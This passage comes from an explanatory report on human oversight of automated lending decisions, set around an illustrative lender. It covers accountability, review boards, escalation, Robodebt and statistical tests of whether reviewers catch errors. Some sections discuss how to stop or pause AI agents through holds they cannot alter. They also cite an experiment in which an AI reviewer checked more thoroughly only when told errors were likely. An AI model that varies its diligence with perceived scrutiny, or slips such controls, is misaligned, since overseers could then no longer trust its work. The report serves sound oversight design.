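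The interviewees came from the first author's contacts and from professional networking sites, and all had experience with responsible AI. Only one worked in risk management and compliance, and none was listed as a validator. The study therefore shows that technology, security and strategy staff in finance worry about accountability, but it does not measure how common unclear roles are or how much harm they cause. This concern is consistent with McCormack and colleagues' interviews, in which most participants wanted clearer lines of responsibility.

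### Algorithm review boards

Some organisations set up an algorithm review board, a committee that examines AI systems and other algorithms before or during their use. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies published up to August 2025. They report that such boards are "relatively rare in practice" and often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process.

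Two studies are cited for the claim that review boards are rare, and one only partly supports it. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 technical practitioners between July and September 2023. Eight reported a review board or something similar, including everyone in the health sector and both people in the finance industry, so boards were hardly rare in this group. But the researchers deliberately recruited from a mix of sectors, partly at a conference on fairness in AI, so their sample can't show how common boards are elsewhere. Deng and colleagues also describe a recent growth in steering committees and oversight boards. It is therefore uncertain how rare boards are, and the answer probably differs a great deal between a bank and a software start-up.

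Three of the eight boards had no power to decide anything. The other five, including both finance boards, could approve or block a system. The finance boards worked by consensus. Five of the eight boards relied on volunteers, and one interviewee found it hard to get timely contributions from people whose main jobs came first. No interviewee could give a clear threshold for success. One finance board counted overdue findings and the other pointed to the lack of public failures. Neither measure shows that a board improved a decision.

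Boards can also be slow. One finance interviewee said that low-risk approvals might be almost instant, but complex ones took two weeks to a month. In one health organisation, the whole process could take more than a year. These delays may be reasonable for approving a model, but a board that needs two weeks to decide can't be the only body with the authority to stop a system.

Four interviewees worked in organisations where one person could approve algorithms. They valued the speed and the clear responsibility. The drawbacks included too much work, too narrow a range of knowledge, conflicts of interest and disruption when the person left. Hadley and colleagues conclude that a board is preferable, but three of the four organisations also had a board, including both finance firms. The lender could combine the two by having a small board advise the head of validation, who would still sign the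 approval and answer for it.

Deng and colleagues recommend defined roles, dedicated staff, explicit authority to decide and clear routes for raising concerns. Their recommendation is based mostly on what practitioners say. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Only nine included participants from Asia, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that research has neglected compliance officers, legal teams and executives.

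### Conflicts of interest and shared accountability

A table of roles can assign a decision to someone whose interests could lead them to make it badly, even if they are honest. The model owner has a lending target, so may resist a cut-off that sends more cases to review. The compliance officer chose the lenient reading of "reverse", which allows automatic refusals to go out unchecked, and may be reluctant to admit that the complaints now suggest that reading is wrong.

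Conflicts of interest created by pay are the easiest to reduce. The lender can stop tying bonuses to loan volume for anyone who decides on referrals or suspensions, though a model owner who runs consumer lending will still care about volume. Where a conflict remains, someone without it should be able to intervene, as the other three holders of stop authority can. The compliance officer's interpretation needs a second opinion from a lawyer who didn't write it.

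Sharing accountability can leave nobody responsible, even if it seems to solve the problem of a biased individual. Suppose the data scientists notice on Wednesday that refusals of self-employed applicants have risen by half. They tell the compliance officer, who waits for them to find the technical cause, while they wait for the officer to decide whether the pattern is unlawful. On Friday the system is still sending refusals, although both have done what their job descriptions require. Gaube and colleagues found the same risk between two overseers in their hiring example.

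If the model owner alone is accountable for making sure that somebody acts on a problem, the owner can't excuse a delay by blaming the data science or compliance team. The owner has to hear about the problem first, so the data scientists and the compliance officer need a duty to report it. They would still answer for failing to report it or for concealing it.

Committees can blur responsibility too. If approval requires a unanimous vote, each member can block a model, but no single member has to explain why a bad one was approved. Recording each member's vote helps a little, but it helps more to name one person who may go against the committee's advice and must give reasons for doing so.

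### Blame without control

Someone who had little control can also be held accountable, a problem Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". Gaube and colleagues cite Elish's 2019 article when they warn that overseers may become scapegoats for designers or organisations.

The lender's figures show how this could happen to competent reviewers. When drift raised referrals and cut the time for each file to ten minutes, the reviewers missed 90 wrong recommendations a month, up from 36. At their old detection rate, they would have missed 54. The other 36 misses came from the lack of time, and the model owner could have prevented them by adding review hours or restricting the model.

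Each of the 90 files names its reviewer. An investigator who opens one will find the tool purchase in the bank statements and may reasonably ask why the reviewer didn't see it. The file doesn't show that 600 extra cases arrived that month. The lender should therefore record the queue length and the time available with each decision, and check both before judging the reviewer.

The conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out give a fair test of who should answer for a careless decision. The reviewer can be held responsible if they had the relevant information, the power to change the result, and enough time and energy to use both. If any of these was missing, whoever was in charge of providing it should answer first. But a reviewer who had 15 minutes, spent one and wrote "agree with model" is not in a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for a failure they had little control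 over.

Managers can end up in the same position. If the lender makes the model owner accountable for review quality but the finance director refuses to pay for more reviewers, the owner will take the blame for the finance director's decision. One of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees similarly said that staff hired to make AI responsible will fail without a budget, real authority and realistic plans. The owner should at least be able to restrict the model to what the existing reviewers can handle, and the finance director should have to record the refusal.

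### The dispute over case-by-case review

Some financial regulators now doubt that firms should rely so heavily on people to check individual decisions. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that Bank of England and FSB executives thought retaining overall accountability was more important.

The Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden made a related argument the following month at a European Central Bank forum in Portugal. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said the length of software task that the latest AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months by 2024. She called it "unlikely to be realistic" to have a person approve everything an agent does (quoted in FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). She added that "more sophisticated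 governance and accountability frameworks may be needed" (quoted in Banking Exchange, *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules*).

People in the industry had told the Bank much the same. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) records that the rise of agentic AI was challenging the idea of a human in the loop. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), also from February, record that members expected the idea to become increasingly strained. Firms know their own systems, but they would also save money if regulators expected fewer human checks.

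A good argument for putting accountability first is that a model owner who fears the consequences of bad refusals has reason to fix the model for every applicant. A reviewer who corrects the electrician's refusal helps only that applicant. Requiring a person to approve every case can weaken the owner's incentive, because the owner can then blame the approver. The experiments on human review also give little reason to expect a hurried check to make decisions more accurate.

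The opposing argument is that holding a senior manager accountable for the model's results at the end of the year doesn't help an electrician who needs a van this month. The electrician needs someone who can read the bank statements and change the decision. The manager can't do this for 10,000 applicants and may never learn about this one. On this view, case review also respects the applicant's entitlement to a hearing, which matters even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the model. The GDPR's right to human intervention reflects the same concern.

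Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) gives this side some support. The law firm reads the FSB's case studies as showing that successful uses of AI kept meaningful human oversight for material or customer-facing decisions, and a loan refusal is both. But case studies can't show that the oversight caused the success.

The two sides are closer than the headline suggests, though they still disagree about which decisions a person should see before they take effect. Breeden objected to relying on a human for all of an agent's actions, which is compatible with having one for some of them. The FSB's June draft also combines the two approaches. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* lists clear roles and responsibilities among its practices, and Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption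 of AI* (2026) lists human oversight suited to a system's materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. An applicant's right to have a decision changed also doesn't require a person to approve the decision beforehand.

Whether a person should check an AI decision before it takes effect depends largely on whether the lender can undo the harm. The lender can reverse a loan refusal within days, although an electrician who needed the loan to buy a van may lose the van to another buyer. The case for checking in advance is much stronger if an AI system could freeze someone's only bank account, because a correction five days later could come after a missed rent payment.

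### High-volume and agentic systems

The positions require different amounts of reviewer time. In the illustration, the lender's model sends about 2,000 automatic refusals a month. Checking all of them before they go out would take 500 hours a month, which means five more reviewers. Reviewing only the refusals that applicants contested would take 50 hours if they contested a tenth of them.

Having people review only contested refusals is cheaper, but it misses most of the errors. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 refusals are wrong and one in ten refused applicants complains, whether or not the refusal was wrong. A person would then review only four of the 40. The model owner is also accountable for the other 36, and so has to pay for random checks of uncontested refusals and reopen similar cases when a complaint reveals a fault. If the owner does neither, those 36 applicants get no benefit from the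 owner's "overall accountability".

Advance approval is even harder with an AI agent, because each application involves many actions. If an agent took ten actions on each of 10,000 applications a month, a person who spent 20 seconds approving each action would need more than 550 hours and would be doing the clerk's job again. Many of the actions, such as opening a bank statement, would not need approval.

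According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB said in October that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval. At the lender, an agent could request a missing document without approval but would need it to send a refusal or pay out a loan. Changing a trigger would affect applicants in the same way as changing the referral cut-off, so the model owner should be accountable for any change and consult the same people.

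Stopping an agent also takes more preparation than suspending the lender's scoring model, which just stops producing new scores. An agent may have refusal letters waiting to go out and requests for documents that applicants are already answering. The person who stops it must be able to cut off its access to the letter and payment systems at once, and someone has to take over the unfinished applications. If several agents work together, another agent may carry on using the stopped one's output. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight of such systems may be infeasible, and suggest that the systems may need guardrails before deployment. For the lender, that would mean a payment system that automatically rejects any loan above the agent's limit.

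## How a problem is escalated from one team to another

Escalation means passing a problem to someone with more authority or different expertise, under a stated rule. The reviewers who read loan files at the lender can't stop the system. They have to pass their concerns to someone who can act on them, because the four managers allowed to stop the system don't read the files. Without a rule, a reviewer has to guess whom to tell, and the recipient has to guess whether to act.

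### The parts of an escalation path

The table shows the rule the lender might write for one problem, too little time for each review. The figures and deadlines are illustrative.

| Part | The lender's rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | For two working days, reviews average under 15 minutes or more than 70 referrals arrive a day |
| Evidence | Queue length, review times and any decisions the reviewer now doubts |
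| Recipient | Head of data science, with copies to the model owner, validation and compliance |
| Deadline | A reply the same day, and findings within two working days |
| Interim protection | Reviewers return to 15 minutes a file, and the remaining applications wait |
| Decision | The model owner restricts the system, adds review hours, or explains in writing why neither is necessary |
| Record | Who reported what and when, each team's findings, the decision and the reasons |
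| Feedback | The model owner tells the reviewer the outcome within one working day |

The reviewer has to report what they saw but doesn't have to prove its cause, which only the data scientists can do. Finding the cause takes days, and without interim protection applicants would keep getting hurried decisions. Feedback encourages reviewers to keep reporting problems, because people who never hear back tend to conclude that nobody is listening.

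AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* advises organisations to set separate escalation paths for each AI system, because even technically similar systems can have different effects. The lender might be able to leave a fault in its marketing software for a week, but it should deal with a fault in its loan decisions sooner.

### Where different problems should go

If a reviewer can't explain an applicant's large cash deposits, they can ask a senior reviewer for help, and only that application has to wait. A pattern across cases, such as repeated overrides because of tool purchases, should go to the data scientists, who can count how often it happens.

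A suspected legal breach should go straight to compliance. For example, a reviewer might notice that a colleague confirms refusals without opening the files. The reviewer doesn't need to be certain that this is a breach, because reviewers aren't lawyers. A disagreement between teams goes to the chief risk officer.

People can easily mistake one kind of problem for another. If reviewers treat 20 tool purchases as 20 difficult cases, they may get a good answer on each while the model keeps making the same mistake. If staff treat a suspected breach as a pattern, it may wait months for more data. When a problem could be either of two kinds, the lender should send it to the recipients for both.

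### The rise from 1,200 to 1,800 referrals

Suppose a comparison website for tradespeople starts listing the lender's loans. The self-employed share of applications doubles, and referrals rise from 1,200 to 1,800 a month, or from 60 to 90 a working day. To keep up, the three reviewers cut each review from 15 minutes to 10. They should report this after two days, but each assumes the busy spell will pass. After ten working days they have decided 900 files in 10-minute reviews.

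On Monday morning one reviewer reports the shorter reviews, attaches the queue figures and names two refusals that now seem doubtful. The reviewers immediately go back to spending 15 minutes on each file. At that pace they finish 60 files a day, and the other 30 wait.

By Wednesday the data scientists have confirmed model drift. Their own alert had not gone off because the change in the mix of applicants was too small to trigger it. They trace 25 of the 30 extra files a day to the website.

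By Thursday the validator has reassessed the conditions of use. The lender has broken one of them for two weeks by giving reviewers less than the required 15 minutes per file. The validator also doubts that the website's customers resemble the self-employed borrowers in the training data, and concludes that the approval doesn't cover these customers until somebody has tested the model on their applications.

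The compliance officer starts on Monday too, without waiting for the validator. More than half of the referred applicants are now self-employed, so the delay mainly affects them. The officer also asks whether the hurried reviews were thorough enough to count as human decisions, and drafts a message to everyone who is waiting.

On Friday the model owner stops the system from accepting applications from the website. This removes 25 of the extra files a day, and the owner pays for another 75 minutes of review to cover the other five. Because the restriction mainly affects self-employed people, the officer insists that they still be able to apply directly and that the owner reconsider the restriction within two weeks.

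By then 150 applications are waiting. The lender gives each applicant a new decision date and a number to call if the delay would cause a serious loss, such as losing a van the seller won't hold. Reviewers take these urgent cases first, then the oldest.

The 900 past decisions are harder to correct. If one recommendation in ten was wrong and the reviewers caught only half of those, they missed about 45, and nobody knows which. Suppose the lender refused 400 of the 900 applicants. A different reviewer reads those files without seeing the first decision, and the lender offers a loan to anyone it should have approved. It doesn't withdraw loans it has already paid out, but the data scientists watch repayments on those loans more closely.

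The waiting files and the second reviews take about 138 hours, so the owner borrows two loan officers from another department for two weeks. The owner also tells the reviewer what the report led to, and has the system count referrals automatically so the next alert doesn't depend on a busy person.

### When three teams disagree

Suppose instead that the head of data science had opposed the restriction. The head says the model is accurate because its overall error rate has risen only from 2.5 to 3 per cent. The validator disputes the 3 per cent figure because it is based on the assumption that the website's customers behave like earlier self-employed borrowers, and the website customers' loans are too new to show whether they will repay. The compliance officer sees a possible breach of Article 22 of the GDPR, because hurried reviewers may simply have confirmed the model's refusals.

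All three teams could be right, because the model can be accurate on average while the evidence about one group is weak, and even an accurate model can be part of an unlawful process. A vote wouldn't resolve the disagreement, so the head of validation decides whether the evidence meets the conditions of approval, and a lawyer who didn't write the lender's original interpretation advises on Article 22. The chief risk officer then decides, within two working days, whether the system may continue and with what limits. That decision can't make an unlawful practice lawful, so the compliance officer may still take the matter to the board.

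Until the decision, the lender follows the most cautious team as long as it can reverse the precaution later. It holds refusals of self-employed applicants and requires every review to last at least 15 minutes. This lets any team slow the business for two days, even if that team turns out to be wrong. Holding refusals also delays applicants, since someone refused on Monday could go to another lender on Tuesday.

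Each team writes down its position and what evidence would change its mind. The data scientists might write that they would accept the restriction if the model proved wrong for more than 15 per cent of the website's applicants. The chief risk officer records which arguments they rejected and why, and sets a date to review the decision. If the minutes said only "the committee agreed to continue", the next validator would not know that anyone had objected.

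### Handing over a case because a fact is missing

An AI system can also escalate a case to a reviewer. Organisations often tell the system to pass "complex cases" to a person, but Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, point out that this leaves complexity undefined. They propose that the system hand over a case when it can't reliably establish a fact on which the decision depends. If it can look the fact up, it should do that first. In their customer-service example, the system escalates when it can't tell whether an upset customer wants to be heard or wants a refund figure.

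The lender could replace "refer unusual incomes" with "refer when the system can't tell whether a business purchase caused a low balance", so that the reviewer knows what to find out.

Li and Zhao also distinguish two ways to learn from a failure. The organisation may only need to move a threshold if the facts already in use explain the failure, but otherwise it needs to add a new fact. No threshold for account balances would separate the electrician's tool purchase from a loss of income, so data scientists would not fix the fault by moving the threshold.

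They predict that such rules would reduce both missed and unnecessary escalations, but they haven't tested this. Such rules also cover only the facts someone has anticipated, so the lender should keep its broader rule that refers all self-employed applicants.

Evidence from workplaces is limited but more concrete. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) draws on studies of a German car manufacturer and a pump manufacturer that used software to warn of equipment faults. At the pump manufacturer, service technicians and data analysts worked out together why the AI had flagged something unusual, and could then add a rule to the company's conventional software, which was easier to understand. The analysts also met the developers every week, so problems from customers' sites reached the people who could change the system.

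At the car manufacturer, managers considered letting only a few "key users" adjust the warnings, because other staff might change the settings to give themselves less work. Machine operators feared that the key users would be overloaded and too far from the machines. An alternative was to let operators try out changes and have a team decide which to keep.

Herrmann recommends that organisations reconfigure a system if staff keep making the same correction, and that they make sure other teams can understand an override that affects them. The car study included only four in-depth interviews, and the chapter describes possible arrangements without measuring which work best.

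### Robodebt and the warnings that led to no decision

Robodebt, Australia's welfare debt scheme, is also a well-documented case of officials passing on legal concerns without resolving them. It used automated rules rather than modern AI. The software spread a person's annual pay evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then truthfully reported no income in the second, would seem to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight. Unless the person could show otherwise, the government demanded money back. It wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

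The Department of Human Services developed and ran the scheme in consultation with the Department of Social Services. In November 2014 Social Services received legal advice that averaging income in this way did not comply with legislation, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Social Services dropped its objection in 2015 after assurances that the scheme wouldn't use averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that a Human Services manager had intentionally misled Social Services staff about this. It also criticised a senior Social Services official for not checking that Human Services kept its word, and found that the official later misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

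Further warnings came in 2017. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'* (2023) reported that in January an in-house lawyer called the arguments for averaging "weak" and urged the department to get advice from the government's own law practice. The Canberra Times reported that Colleen Taylor, a front-line worker, wrote to the head of Human Services to warn that the head was "being misled" about how the scheme worked. The head sent her concerns about a suspected legal breach to the "relevant line area", which ran the scheme, rather than to the department's lawyers, according to The Northern Daily Leader.

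In July a barrister argued in a public lecture that averaging was inconsistent with social security law. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a Human Services lawyer emailed the main points to the chief counsel during the lecture. The chief counsel sent a summary to the head of the department that evening, and it came back four days later with the handwritten words "Noted Thanks". The chief counsel didn't specifically ask anyone to investigate the argument, relying on the legal team to offer further advice if it saw a need. The lawyer mainly responsible for such advice couldn't recall anything coming of it.

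These people passed the information on quickly and kept a record of it. But nobody had to decide by a set date whether the barrister was right, and the scheme kept running in the meantime. It had paused in January 2017 to improve how it treated recipients, then resumed with the legal question unresolved.

The Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging process were unlawful. Two months later, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on that basis, according to the timeline in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports that about 930,000 of the scheme's 1.15 million income reviews took place after the start of 2017, which gives an idea of the delay's effect.

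The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they hadn't. It also recommended that they share legal advice where their work overlapped, respond to feedback from front-line staff, and stop recovering a debt while it was in dispute unless the law expressly allowed them to continue. A lender could adopt similar rules, and shouldn't accept "noted" as a response to a legal concern.

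Deadlines and records won't stop someone who deliberately misleads a colleague. The Australian Public Service Commission examined officials' conduct and found that too few people checked whether others had kept their assurances. If the lender's data scientists say they have fixed a fault, the validator should repeat the test that revealed it.

### Too many alerts and other ways a path fails

False alarms wear people down. At the car manufacturer Herrmann describes, every warning required an on-site inspection, and so many warnings were groundless that operators risked losing trust in the system. Suppose the lender checks 20 groups of applicants every working day, 20 days a month, and 5 per cent of the checks raise a false alarm. That makes 20 false alarms a month, which would take 40 hours to investigate at two hours each. The lender could investigate only alerts that persist for two days,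 but it would then learn of real problems a day later.

A rule to escalate "serious problems" is likely to produce too few reports, because each person can decide that a problem isn't serious enough. A threshold such as 70 referrals a day is clearer, but people can use it to justify ignoring 69 a day for months. The lender can let staff escalate anything that worries them even if it is below the threshold, and accept that some of these reports will waste time.

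Staff may also keep quiet because they fear punishment. The reviewer who reported the shorter reviews was also admitting to ten days of hurried work, and a manager could use that in the next appraisal. Li and Zhao warn that lasting records of named people's failures can discourage the reports an organisation most needs. They suggest considering whether to keep records for learning separate from those for discipline. The lender could do this and also let reviewers report anonymously to internal audit. But anonymous reports are harder to investigate, and managers may find it harder to deal with a reviewer who really is careless.

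Silence can also make a system seem safer than it is. Li and Zhao give a formula for the highest plausible chance that the next case will reveal a new kind of problem, after *T* cases in a row have revealed none:

**chance ≤ ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ T**

Here δ is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong. With δ at 5 per cent and 1,200 files without a new problem, the limit is about 0.25 per cent. But the formula assumes that cases are independent, that their mix is stable and that people report what they see. If reviewers are afraid to report problems, 1,200 files without a new one are weak evidence for the limit.

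Committees can be too slow even when everyone is honest. If the lender had waited two weeks for a committee without any interim protection, the reviewers would have made another 900 hurried decisions. A manager with stop authority should therefore restrict the system first and let the committee review the restriction afterwards, even though unnecessary stops will lose some income.

### Agents that act before anyone can respond

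An AI agent can process many cases before anyone answers a message about a problem. If the lender's agent handled 10,000 applications a month around the clock, it would process about 14 an hour, or nearly 900 between five o'clock on Friday and nine o'clock on Monday. Even with a four-hour deadline for a human response, it could process more than 50 before anyone replied.

For agents, the interim protection therefore has to start automatically. AI Forum New Zealand recommends building in features such as pausing, and the lender could build a pause into the software that controls access to its payment and letter systems, where the agent can't change it. If refusals reached twice their usual hourly rate, that software would hold every payment and refusal letter. The agent could keep reading bank statements and drafting letters, because a person can discard that work later, whereas a payment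 or a refusal is much harder to undo.

If the first person doesn't respond to an alert within an hour, it should go to the next person on the rota. The payments and letters should stay on hold in the meantime, because silence mustn't count as permission to release them. The lender has to pay for that rota, and a false alarm on Friday night could delay hundreds of sound loans. The person on call therefore needs the power to release urgent cases individually without restarting everything else. For example, they might release an approved loan for a van that the seller will hold only until Saturday.

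## How to test whether oversight works

An on-call rota and an automatic hold on refusals can seem well designed and still fail the first time the lender needs them on a Saturday. The lender has to test them and know what kind of evidence each test provides.

### Evidence that a control exists, runs and reduces harm

For the rule that gives reviewers at least 15 minutes per file, a page in the staff manual is evidence that the control exists, and timestamps showing that each file stayed open that long are evidence that reviewers carried it out. Neither shows that applicants got better decisions, because a reviewer can spend 15 minutes on a file and still miss the electrician's tool purchase.

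The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, makes a similar distinction in *A guide to AI audits*. Its auditors typically check that policies are in place, that staff follow them and that the controls are adequate.

To show that oversight reduces harm, the lender needs to know what would have happened without it. Langer and colleagues suggest in their seminar report measuring an AI system's performance with and without oversight. The lender can do this without withdrawing review from anyone, because it keeps the AI's original recommendation on every referred file. Experienced staff can re-read a sample of these files and count the errors in the recommendations and in the final decisions. At the illustrative rates used earlier, review cuts errors from 120 a month to about 58.

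### Checklists and empirical tests

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of testing compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act. One is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm, for example, that a stop button exists and that overseers have had training on the system's limits. Checklist audits are cheap, but an organisation can tick every box and still have ineffective oversight. An auditor can also always add more specific items, such as a maximum shift length, so the list has no natural end.

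In an empirical test, people oversee a system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers notice wrong outputs and override them correctly. Researchers can also compare two designs, such as different ways of explaining a recommendation. The results are direct evidence of whether oversight works, but producing them requires research expertise and often several studies. Findings from one workplace may not apply in another, and it is unclear how soon to repeat a test after a model update or a change of staff.

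Both methods struggle with requirements that have no agreed right answer. Fairness, for instance, has several definitions that can't all be satisfied at once.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. That would miss the clerk who approves each decision in 20 seconds, because an override button and a training certificate could be enough for a clear pass on the checklist. The lender would do better to run empirical tests on the controls whose failure would hurt applicants most, regardless of the checklist results. The paper is a position paper, so it doesn't measure how well either method works.

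It also warns that an organisation can justify almost any design in hindsight. The lender should therefore set its pass marks before testing. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, expects a documented plan with the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. The lender's validators have already set one pass mark, a detection rate of 0.6. A measured rate below that may trigger another validation.

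### Inserting known errors into the queue

The validators approved the model on condition that the lender measure the detection rate again within three months. This rate is difficult to measure with ordinary files because nobody knows in advance which recommendations are wrong, so the validators can add files with known errors to the reviewers' queue.

Data protection authorities have suggested similar tests. The Dutch authority's draft guidance, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), describes "mystery shopping", in which someone deliberately introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether the human assessor disagrees. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) announced the final version that July. The EDPS describes software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the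 screener whether they caught them. Such feedback helps people learn, but it would teach the lender's reviewers what test files look like, so the validators should withhold it until they have finished measuring.

In this illustration, the validators build 60 files from closed applications, changing the names and identifying details. Each has a recommendation that a panel of experienced staff agrees is wrong. The validators add 20 files a month to the queue for three months, because adding all 60 in one month would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 10 to about 14 per cent, which might change how reviewers work. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer made more checks when told that the error rate was higher.

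The reviewers catch 42 of the 60, so the estimated detection rate is 70 per cent. A different set of 60 files would probably have given a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval shows how much difference chance could make, where *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number of files and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence:

**[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

For 42 of 60, the interval runs from about 57 to 80 per cent. The lower end is well above 38 per cent, the rate below which reviews cost the lender more than they save, but below the validators' mark of 60 per cent. The lender has therefore passed without showing convincingly that the true rate is at least 60 per cent. With 240 files and the same 70 per cent result, the interval would narrow to about 64 to 75 per cent, but reviewing the files would take 60 hours instead of 15.

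### Keeping test files away from applicants

The validators should never plant a wrong recommendation in a live application, because a reviewer who missed it would harm a real person. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends regular tests with inserted anomalies, but only where they don't affect individuals or impair the operators' performance.

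Each of the lender's test files therefore carries a marker that reviewers can't see. The letter, payment and credit-reporting systems reject any file with that marker, and the validators confirm this with a few trial files before the test begins. The data scientists exclude the test files from monthly results and from training data, so that the next model doesn't learn from borrowers who don't exist. Reviewing the files takes five hours a month, and the model owner has to add that much reviewer time so that real applicants don't wait longer.

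Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not which files are tests. The Dutch draft warns that monitoring can make assessors less willing to question an algorithm. It cites a handbook for Polish employment offices, which told staff that the system recorded every change they made. Staff who feared punishment for mistakes rarely went against the algorithm.

The results are also too imprecise to judge individual reviewers. If one of the three caught 9 of their 20 test files, the interval would run from about 26 to 66 per cent. The lender should use the test to improve the job, and investigate further before drawing conclusions about anyone.

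### Measuring false overrides

A high detection rate alone doesn't show that review helps, because someone who overrides every recommendation catches every error. The lender also needs the false override rate.

Inserted files give only an imprecise estimate of how often reviewers wrongly change sound recommendations, because such changes are rare. If reviewers wrongly changed one of 60 sound recommendations, the estimate would be 1.7 per cent, with an interval from about 0.3 to 9 per cent. At 9 per cent, they would wrongly change about 97 sound recommendations a month, more than the 84 bad ones they correct.

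Real overrides provide more evidence. In the illustrative month, reviewers override 106 recommendations. A panel re-reads those files mixed with 106 others in which the reviewer followed the AI. The panel sees neither the recommendation nor the decision. If it finds that 22 overrides were mistakes, and an estimated 1,080 of the 1,200 recommendations were right, the false override rate is 22 out of 1,080, or about 2 per cent. An error in that estimate hardly matters, since with 1,140 right recommendations the rate would still be 1.9 per cent.

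Reading all 212 files once takes 53 hours. The panel can be wrong too, so two members should read some of the files separately and record how often they disagree.

### Why obvious errors flatter the result

Suppose that 30 of the 60 inserted errors were obvious, such as an income with an extra zero, and 30 were subtle, such as a tool purchase that looks like a loss of income. Suppose also that the reviewers caught 28 of the obvious errors and 14 of the subtle ones, for the same total of 42. If only a fifth of the model's real errors are obvious, the detection rate in ordinary work would be about 56 per cent, which is below the validators' threshold. The Wilson interval doesn't reflect this problem, because it accounts for chance but not for unrepresentative test files.

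Experiments with AI reviewers show how much detection rates depend on the choice of errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted 177 errors into astrophysics papers and 180 into machine-learning papers. Averaged across error types, almost every system caught more errors when they were more blatant. Detection also varied by type, with one system catching 53 per cent of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers but only 9 per cent of the citation errors.

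In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The lender's test should therefore include files with something missing, such as a page of a bank statement. Litvak did not measure false alarms and does not know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

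Time also affects the result. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* caught a third of the planted errors when it looked up one line of a financial statement, and all of them when it looked up nine. None of these experiments tested people, but loan reviewers probably also find subtle errors harder to catch than obvious ones, and do worse in five minutes than in 25.

The validators could copy past errors found through complaints and overrides. These are realistic, but somebody noticed them, so they may be easier to spot than average. Random checks can find some of the errors that nobody noticed.

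### Random checks of automated decisions

Inserting errors tests the reviewers, but they never see the 8,800 applications that the system decides alone. To check those, the lender can have someone re-read a random sample.

If the true error rate is *q*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For 300 cases, that chance is 5 per cent when *q* is about 1 per cent. Finding no errors in 300 cases therefore gives an approximate 95 per cent upper limit of 1 per cent on the error rate. For any large sample with no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately the same limit. At the lender, an error rate of 1 per cent would still mean 88 wrong decisions a month.

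This limit assumes that the checker recognises every error. If the checker notices only half of them, the limit is about 2 per cent. In the earlier illustration, about 130 of the 8,800 automated decisions were wrong, so only about one in 90 samples of 300 decisions would contain no errors. If the checker finds none, this lender should therefore doubt the checker before trusting the result. The validators can test the checker by adding a few known errors to the sample.

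Finding no errors in the sample also gives less assurance about small groups. About 68 of the 300 cases would be refusals, and if none of them contained errors, the upper limit on the error rate for refusals would be about 4 per cent. The lender should draw a separate sample of refusals because they are the decisions most likely to hurt an applicant.

The EDPS checklist recommends sampling both positive and negative outcomes and gives 10 per cent of decision logs as an example. Re-reading 10 per cent of the lender's automated cases in full would take 220 hours, compared with 75 hours for 300 cases. Precision depends mostly on the number of cases sampled, so a bank with ten times as many applications wouldn't need a sample ten times as large.

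Checking only the cases that software flags can't replace a random sample. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in a US food assistance programme. Even when the AI caught every error of the types it could detect, 21 jurisdictions reached their target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, compared with 27 if they also did ordinary reviews. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the gap arises because some types of error never trigger a flag, which is also true in lending.

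### Measures and how people could game them

The lender needs a few measures it can track every month or quarter. The EDPS suggests error detection and override frequency, among others, and the seminar report by Langer and colleagues adds costs, overseers' cognitive load and time to resolution. The table shows a possible set. One team collects each figure, and someone outside that team checks it.

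| Measure | Who collects it | Who checks it | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
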